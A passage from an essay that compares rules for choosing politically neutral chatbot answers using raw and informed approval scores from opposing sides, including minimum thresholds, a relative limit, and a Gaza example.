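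A fourth rule sets a minimum for raw approval, then picks the answer with the highest equal informed approval among those that meet it. A minimum of 0.60 on each side excludes R, and Q wins. Ordinary readers like Q a little less than P, but their approval of Q lasts when they learn more. Of the four rules, this one best serves both purposes of neutrality, because the minimum protects trust and the informed scores give some evidence of fairness.

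It does give up R, the answer that informed people on both sides like best. Because each side has to reach the minimum, readers who dislike any mention of the other side's case could block a good answer. On some questions, no answer would qualify. If Stray is right that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of even the best answer about Gaza, a fixed minimum of 60% would rule out every answer.

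The developer could instead limit how far an answer may fall below the best equal raw approval that any tested answer achieved on that question. The best in the table is 0.70, so a limit of 0.10 again leaves P and Q, and Q wins. On the Gaza question, the same limit would accept answers with at least 10% approval on each side. With a limit of 0.20, R would win in the table, so the choice of limit can change the winner, and the developer can't determine the right limit from the ratings. The developer should publish the limit before seeing the scores, because afterwards it could pick whichever limit favours the answer its chatbot already gives.
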